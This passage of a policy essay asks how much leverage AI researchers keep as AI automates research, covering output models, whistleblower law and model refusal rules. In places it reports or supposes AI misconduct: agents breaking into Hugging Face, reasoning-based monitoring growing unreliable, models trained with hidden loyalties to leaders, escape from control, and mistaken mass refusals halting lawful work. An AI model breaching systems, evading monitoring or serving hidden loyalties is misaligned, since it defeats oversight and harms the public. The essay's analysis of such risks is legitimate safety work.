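Suppose human work makes up 10 per cent and σ is 2. Then r is ½ and the formula becomes Y = (0.1 × √H + 0.9 × √A)². If all the people leave, H is zero and output is 0.9² = 0.81, a fall of 19 per cent. The employer loses more than the 10 per cent that the people contributed, because the AI's work was more productive alongside theirs. The employer could make up the loss by running about 23 per cent more AI.

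If σ is ½, then r is −1 and Y = 1/(0.1/H + 0.9/A). As H shrinks towards zero, 0.1/H grows without limit, so output falls towards zero however much AI there is. The same happens for every elasticity of 1 or less.

The table gives the fall in output if everyone leaves, for three possible human shares. The first is the share left for people if Anthropic's 26 per cent is taken literally as AI's share of the value. This is a high estimate of AI's share, because people supervised the work it led.

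| Elasticity of substitution | Humans 74% | Humans 50% | Humans 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 74% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 83% | 60% | 13% |
| 2 | 93% | 75% | 19% |
| 1.25 | over 99% | 97% | 41% |
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, a walkout by the whole research staff would have crippled Anthropic in August 2026 whatever the elasticity. If AI's share keeps rising, the elasticity will matter much more. At a human share of 10 per cent, a total walkout might reduce the company's research by a tenth or stop it entirely, depending on the elasticity.

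The value of σ matters less in smaller walkouts. With the human share at 10 per cent, losing half the people lowers output by 6 per cent if σ is 2 and by 9 per cent if σ is ½. Losing nine in ten lowers it by 13 per cent and 47 per cent respectively. So even where people are essential as a group, the first to leave do little damage, and an employer could wrongly conclude from a few resignations that it needs nobody.

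Figures for a total walkout are extrapolations, because economists usually estimate elasticities from small changes and nobody has observed a frontier company operating without researchers. The evidence so far suggests that people and AI are complements. According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, yet METR found that progress had only about doubled. Something other than code was limiting progress, though it may have been computing power as much as people.

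Coding and the rest of a researcher's work are probably not strict complements, meaning tasks that are always needed in fixed proportions. If they were, a researcher who spent half her time on each could at most double her work, and the code she needed for it, even if coding became instant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. So either coding can partly replace other work or much of the extra code adds little. Thomas Kwa of METR argued from the same figure that agents had more than doubled what researchers get done, but some of his colleagues disagree.

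### Labour against computing power

AI labour also competes with experiments for computing power, so it matters how well research labour can replace computing power. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which would make the two good substitutes. Another version, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave roughly zero, which would make extra labour useless without extra chips.

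Others have assumed a value or worked backwards from the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, assumes an elasticity of 1, with labour and computing power equally important. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she estimates how much labour's contribution must rise for overall progress to double. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Labour is only half of what produces better algorithms, so its contribution has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff guess that its internal models speed them up about twelve times.

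*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published earlier in 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a wider range of estimates. Its own guess was that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double. The AI Futures Project's model implied about eight times. Anthropic had written that doubling would take a speed-up roughly ten times larger than the one it saw, which implied about 40 times. The autumn figures fit the lower estimates better, if the staff's own guesses are anywhere near right.

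If the speed of progress is proportional to research labour raised to a fixed power, the three estimates imply powers of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. A walkout that cut research labour by 19 per cent, as in the example with σ at 2, would then slow progress by 9, 7 or 4 per cent. At the elasticity near zero that Whitfill and Wu found in one version, it would slow progress by anything from nothing to 19 per cent, depending on whether chips or labour were in short supply. A walkout therefore does less damage when chips, which the employer owns, are scarce.

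A tenfold speed-up from AI means researchers would take ten times as long without it. It doesn't measure how much AI could do without researchers. A taxi can carry its driver ten times as fast as he could walk, but it still needs him to drive. A tenfold speed-up is therefore not evidence that AI could do nine tenths of the work alone.

### The last people needed

Suppose again that human work makes up 10 per cent of the value and σ is ½, and AI work grows tenfold while the number of people stays the same. Output rises about fivefold, and the human share rises from 10 to 53 per cent because human work is now scarce relative to AI work. If σ were 2, the human share would fall to 3 per cent. So if people and AI are complements, better AI makes the remaining people more valuable until it can do their tasks too.

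As long as a project is worthless without its last human team, that team can get the employer to give up almost any use of the technology. Once AI can do the team's work nearly as well, the team can win only concessions that matter very little to the employer. The team's bargaining power can collapse without any warning in the weeks before.

Estimates of when that day might come vary. OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that does more than carry out assigned tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of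 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If the people still needed want promises about how their employer will use the models, they may have one to two years to get them.

It is unclear who these last people would be. In one of the futures that Anthropic described in June, as reported by The Decoder, 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. A group of 100 could meet in one room and agree to stop, so it would be far easier to organise than a staff of thousands. But an employer could also choose every member of such a small group for loyalty and make them all rich.

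The tasks that agents do least tend to belong to managers. In OpenAI's account, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. If those tasks are the last to be automated, much of the leverage will end up with the executives whom staff want to influence, and a research engineer who objects to a contract may have lost her leverage long before then.

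### An AI staff loyal to a few leaders

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument beyond the laboratory. They write that even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperformed the best human experts and could control robots would let a leader replace them with systems loyal to him alone. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force. His own supporters would also lose what hold they had over him, because he could replace them too.

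The three estimate that if AI became as efficient as the human brain in its use of computing, a company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working day and night. When the air traffic controllers struck in 1981, the FAA needed 3,000 supervisors to go back to the screens, but an employer with this many AI workers could manage without such help.

In one of their scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. The system will then do things that are unethical but legal, which might include building a hidden loyalty to the company's leaders into the next generation of models. That generation could pass the loyalty on to the one after, and eventually to military systems. Human engineers asked to do this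 could refuse or tell a journalist. With no people on the project, the public would lose both protections at once.

Their argument has two main weak points. The AI it describes goes far beyond what existed when they wrote, and in late 2026 models still cannot run the most important parts of training alone. The argument also depends on the AI being loyal to particular people, which the three do not expect by default, since there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ordinary ethical norms. But they worry that leaders have their own reasons to push for obedience and often get their way, especially when things are rushed. They want companies to train research models to refuse to insert hidden loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers.

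The argument holds even if no one is planning a coup, because a company that automates its research just to save money and time removes the same check.

### Sign-off, bottlenecks and unreliable models

Companies and governments could require a person to approve every important step. Someone who must sign before a model is trained or released has leverage even without doing the research. But the employer usually chooses who signs, and can appoint someone else if that person refuses. The Next Web's report on Anthropic also describes human review of code as what limits the speed of the work. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to relax a rule that slows it down, unless a law forbids it.

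A second objection is that research will run into limits that more AI labour cannot remove. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and it thinks computing power may matter more later. Researchers gain leverage for as long as human judgement is the bottleneck, but a shortage of computing power would slow progress without giving them any. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed its analysis of the subject from the published report.

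The objection that offers staff the most hope is that companies cannot yet trust their models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected "confidence in monitoring" to increasingly limit progress. Researchers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work, and he warned that this was becoming less reliable. If he is right, the people who can tell whether a model is safe to use will be the hardest to replace, and they are also the most likely to object.

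OpenAI has not behaved as though it were short of safety staff. Within about a month of Pachocki's post, it dismissed three of them, evidently expecting to manage without them. It had also worked around a restriction in August, when it moved work on its strongest model, Astra, into more secure environments. The computing it allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. If a company's safety staff refused to approve one model, it could likewise use its chips for another, and it would lose more only if they refused to approve any.

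Unreliable models are also a problem for the leader in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario. He cannot safely dismiss his human staff until he knows that the AI systems will obey him, and he cannot find that out by asking them. He would need people who can inspect the models, and those people would know what he was planning.

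## Influence that does not depend on being irreplaceable

An engineer who knows that her employer is building a hidden loyalty into a model can seriously harm him by revealing it, even if he could hire an equally good engineer tomorrow. Her case satisfies premise 1 but not premise 2, which ties the harm to scarce expertise. Insiders can also gain influence from a legal vote, a public reputation, or rules they write into the technology itself. None of these sources of influence requires scarce expertise, but an employer can find ways round all of them.

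### A vote instead of advice

In 1949 the GAC's physicists were about as hard to replace as anyone in the country, but Truman overruled them because he did not need their agreement. A board of ordinary experts is in a stronger position if the work cannot legally continue without its consent.

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the Department of Energy's weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts to it, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but it may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more power over the civilian reactors it regulates, because no company may run one without its licence.

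For a state-run AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something closer to the NRC. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new scale of computing, and using a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Before each major step, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to new systems, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe enough. Going ahead would take a supermajority. She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

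If such a board had five members and needed four votes to approve a project, any two members could stop it. But a president who replaced one of those two with a supporter would have the four votes. The board's power would therefore depend on how well the law protected its members from removal, rather than on their skill. That protection may be weak. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, four years before Hanson's term was due to end.

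Hastings-Woodhouse also limits the board to technical safety, partly to avoid giving a few experts too much power. The board could stop a model but could not decide what the government does with one it has approved. A similar board in 1945 could have postponed the first nuclear test as unsafe, but it would have had no say in whether to bomb Hiroshima.

### Dissent channels and emergency stops

A board can act on staff concerns only if it hears about them. Several American agencies have dissent channels, through which staff can object to a policy without going through their managers. Some channels only pass the objection to the leadership, which need not act on it, while others require the agency to resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the case, and the objector can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse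 wants a channel that requires objections to be resolved and is open to contractors as well as government staff, with a representative who argues the case so that the objector can stay anonymous.

Szilard's petition ended up in a secret file. A channel that had to resolve objections would at least have produced an answer, though it might still have been no. Fear of retaliation has deterred people from using the existing channels. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, says that whether the law protects people who use them is "untested".

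Her boldest proposal is that any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run. They would contact the senior colleague on duty, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the person who called the halt would send a justification to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would reach the board and a senior official within several hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line.

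The obvious danger is sabotage by a spy or by someone who opposes the whole project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a milder version, in which staff could only request a pause and reviewers would have to respond quickly. She thinks letting staff order a pause themselves is safer if a model could escape control within hours. Requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage from sabotage.

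An hour's halt called by junior staff makes senior people look at a problem they might have preferred to ignore, but it gives nobody much bargaining power. Managers could still hire people who were unlikely to call a halt, and if AI did all the research, there would be no junior staff left to call one.

### What a replaceable person knows

A replaceable employee who knows a damaging secret can use it only if she dares to tell someone who can act on it. Whistleblower laws are meant to make speaking up less dangerous.

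California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law, including a company's failure to report a serious incident within 15 days or a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Staff who work on the risk of serious incidents may also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

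Proving retaliation is usually the hardest part, because employers rarely admit to it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In such disputes, under SB 53, an employee need only show that her report contributed to the dismissal, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway.

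The law has large gaps. It would not protect someone who reported a lawful military use of a model as a catastrophic risk, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to the press or to outside evaluators such as METR. It also excludes contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry. Early drafts included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

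The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors and former staff, and let them report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They could report to regulators, the Justice Department or any member of Congress. Someone who lost her job for reporting could get it back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

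Hastings-Woodhouse worries that AI dangers are too uncertain for anyone to prove that they are "substantial and specific". Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal courts have not interpreted that phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The bill also protects anyone who reasonably believes that such a danger exists, which addresses much of this concern.

But it is still only a bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-September, according to the watchdog POGO (2026), the House had passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. Senators therefore had no chance to vote on the amendment.

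Staff with security clearances are in a different position. Federal law already protects government employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, but not if they give classified information to a journalist, which is usually a crime. They can instead take it to an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, or through set procedures to Congress. Agencies may not withdraw a clearance to punish such a report, but an employee who thinks this has happened must complain to the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, rather than to a court. Inspectors general serve under the president, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In a state-run AI project, a whistleblower might have to rely on people whom the project's leader could remove.

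### Speaking in public

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, even though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press reports. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which objected to broad confidentiality agreements.

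Nothing suggests that OpenAI had trouble replacing Kokotajlo. He had influence because people believed that someone who would give up so much money must be sincere, and because he had seen the work from inside. He later led the AI Futures Project, the group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had read the group's scenario of how AI might develop, though any effect on policy is hard to trace.

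This kind of public standing does not last. A former insider's knowledge of a fast-moving company is soon out of date, and an employer can wait for public attention to fade. A government can also bar its advisers from discussing a subject in public, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb. The scientists who helped pass the 1946 Act had an advantage few dissenters have, because Congress was going to write the law whatever they did.

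### Models that refuse

If AI systems replace staff who might have refused an order, the systems could refuse instead. In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to write such refusals into the rules for how their models behave and into their contracts with governments. The models would have to obey the law and decline to help anyone seize power, and those that do AI research would also have to refuse to help anyone get around security.

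The research rule matters most because it protects the other rules. Suppose a chief executive wants the next model to obey only him. If the current model refuses to help, he must either find engineers who will, and who may tell others, or get hold of a version without the rules. The three therefore want security strong enough to keep even senior executives from accessing such versions.

Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the values the company wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. They want Claude's refusals to play some of the role that refusals by soldiers and employees used to play. Claude should decline to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways" even if Anthropic asks it to. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, calls the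 encouragement of such refusals the document's most striking feature.

The main objection is that whoever trains the model can change the rule. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic does not say who may amend the document or who must approve a change. Askell and her co-authors let Claude object openly to retraining, but not deceive or sabotage the people correcting it, because its values might be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. A dishonest management could use the same openness to correction to train the refusal out. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

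Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a model has adopted a rule. A Lawfare article cites Anthropic's own research on how little anyone can see of a model's inner values.

Refusal is also less dependable among copies of a model than among people. Suppose a leader gives an illegal order to 1,000 officials who decide independently, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing. Almost certainly, about 100 will refuse. If he gives the order to 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a one in ten chance that the model's training makes it refuse, there is a nine in ten chance that every copy obeys. The difference is smaller in practice because people influence one another, but it is still large.

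The same uniformity makes a mistaken refusal dangerous. If a model mistook a lawful emergency order for part of a coup, every copy might stop work at the same time. Even a correct refusal means that a private company has decided in advance which orders of an elected government count as illegitimate. In insisting on "any lawful use", the Pentagon was partly rejecting that idea. The Pentagon could also buy from a company whose models refuse less, so one company's rule constrains a government about as little as one company's contract did.

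Laws that required every supplier's models to refuse the same things would solve that problem. They would also answer part of the complaint about private power, since legislators would decide what the models refuse. But the government would then be writing the rule meant to restrain it. That can work, as it does with constitutions, if courts and legislators can enforce the rule against the executive.

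### Turning leverage into rules

If researchers have one or two years of strong leverage left, they could use it to win a rule that will still bind their employer afterwards. Suppose the employer would lose 29 by ignoring them today and would gain 20 from the use they oppose, so it promises to give up that use. A year later, AI can do their work, and the employer would lose only 1 by ignoring them. Breaking the promise would then gain it 19, so it will keep the promise only if someone else can impose a penalty greater than 19.

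Many past promises had no outside enforcer. Google's ethics board for DeepMind met once, and the company later dropped its pledge on weapons without consulting anyone outside. In early 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. It still delayed a training run that November, but that was its managers' choice. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 worked better. Civilian agencies have run the weapons laboratories ever since, although the armed forces held most of the finished bombs by the end of the 1950s. A company cannot repeal a statute, and even a president usually needs Congress to do it.

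Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give another reason to start early. Nobody yet knows who will control the most powerful systems, so even today's leaders have reason to want limits on whoever does. That reason weakens as one of them pulls ahead. The researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but expect some to survive because no single person can switch them off. For example, a government that can use a model only through the company's servers cannot remove the limits the company enforces there. Safeguards may also keep a leader from noticing an opportunity and being tempted by it.

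Acting early also has a drawback, because the people writing the rules know less about what the rules should say. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to change, its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is difficult to change. Mowshowitz thinks it is much too soon to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, since it is an early attempt to answer very hard questions.

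Researchers could avoid part of this problem by bargaining over procedure. They could ask for a contract, enforceable by outsiders, that bars the company from changing what its models refuse until it has published the change and an outside board has agreed to it. No one would need to know in 2026 what a model should refuse in 2030.
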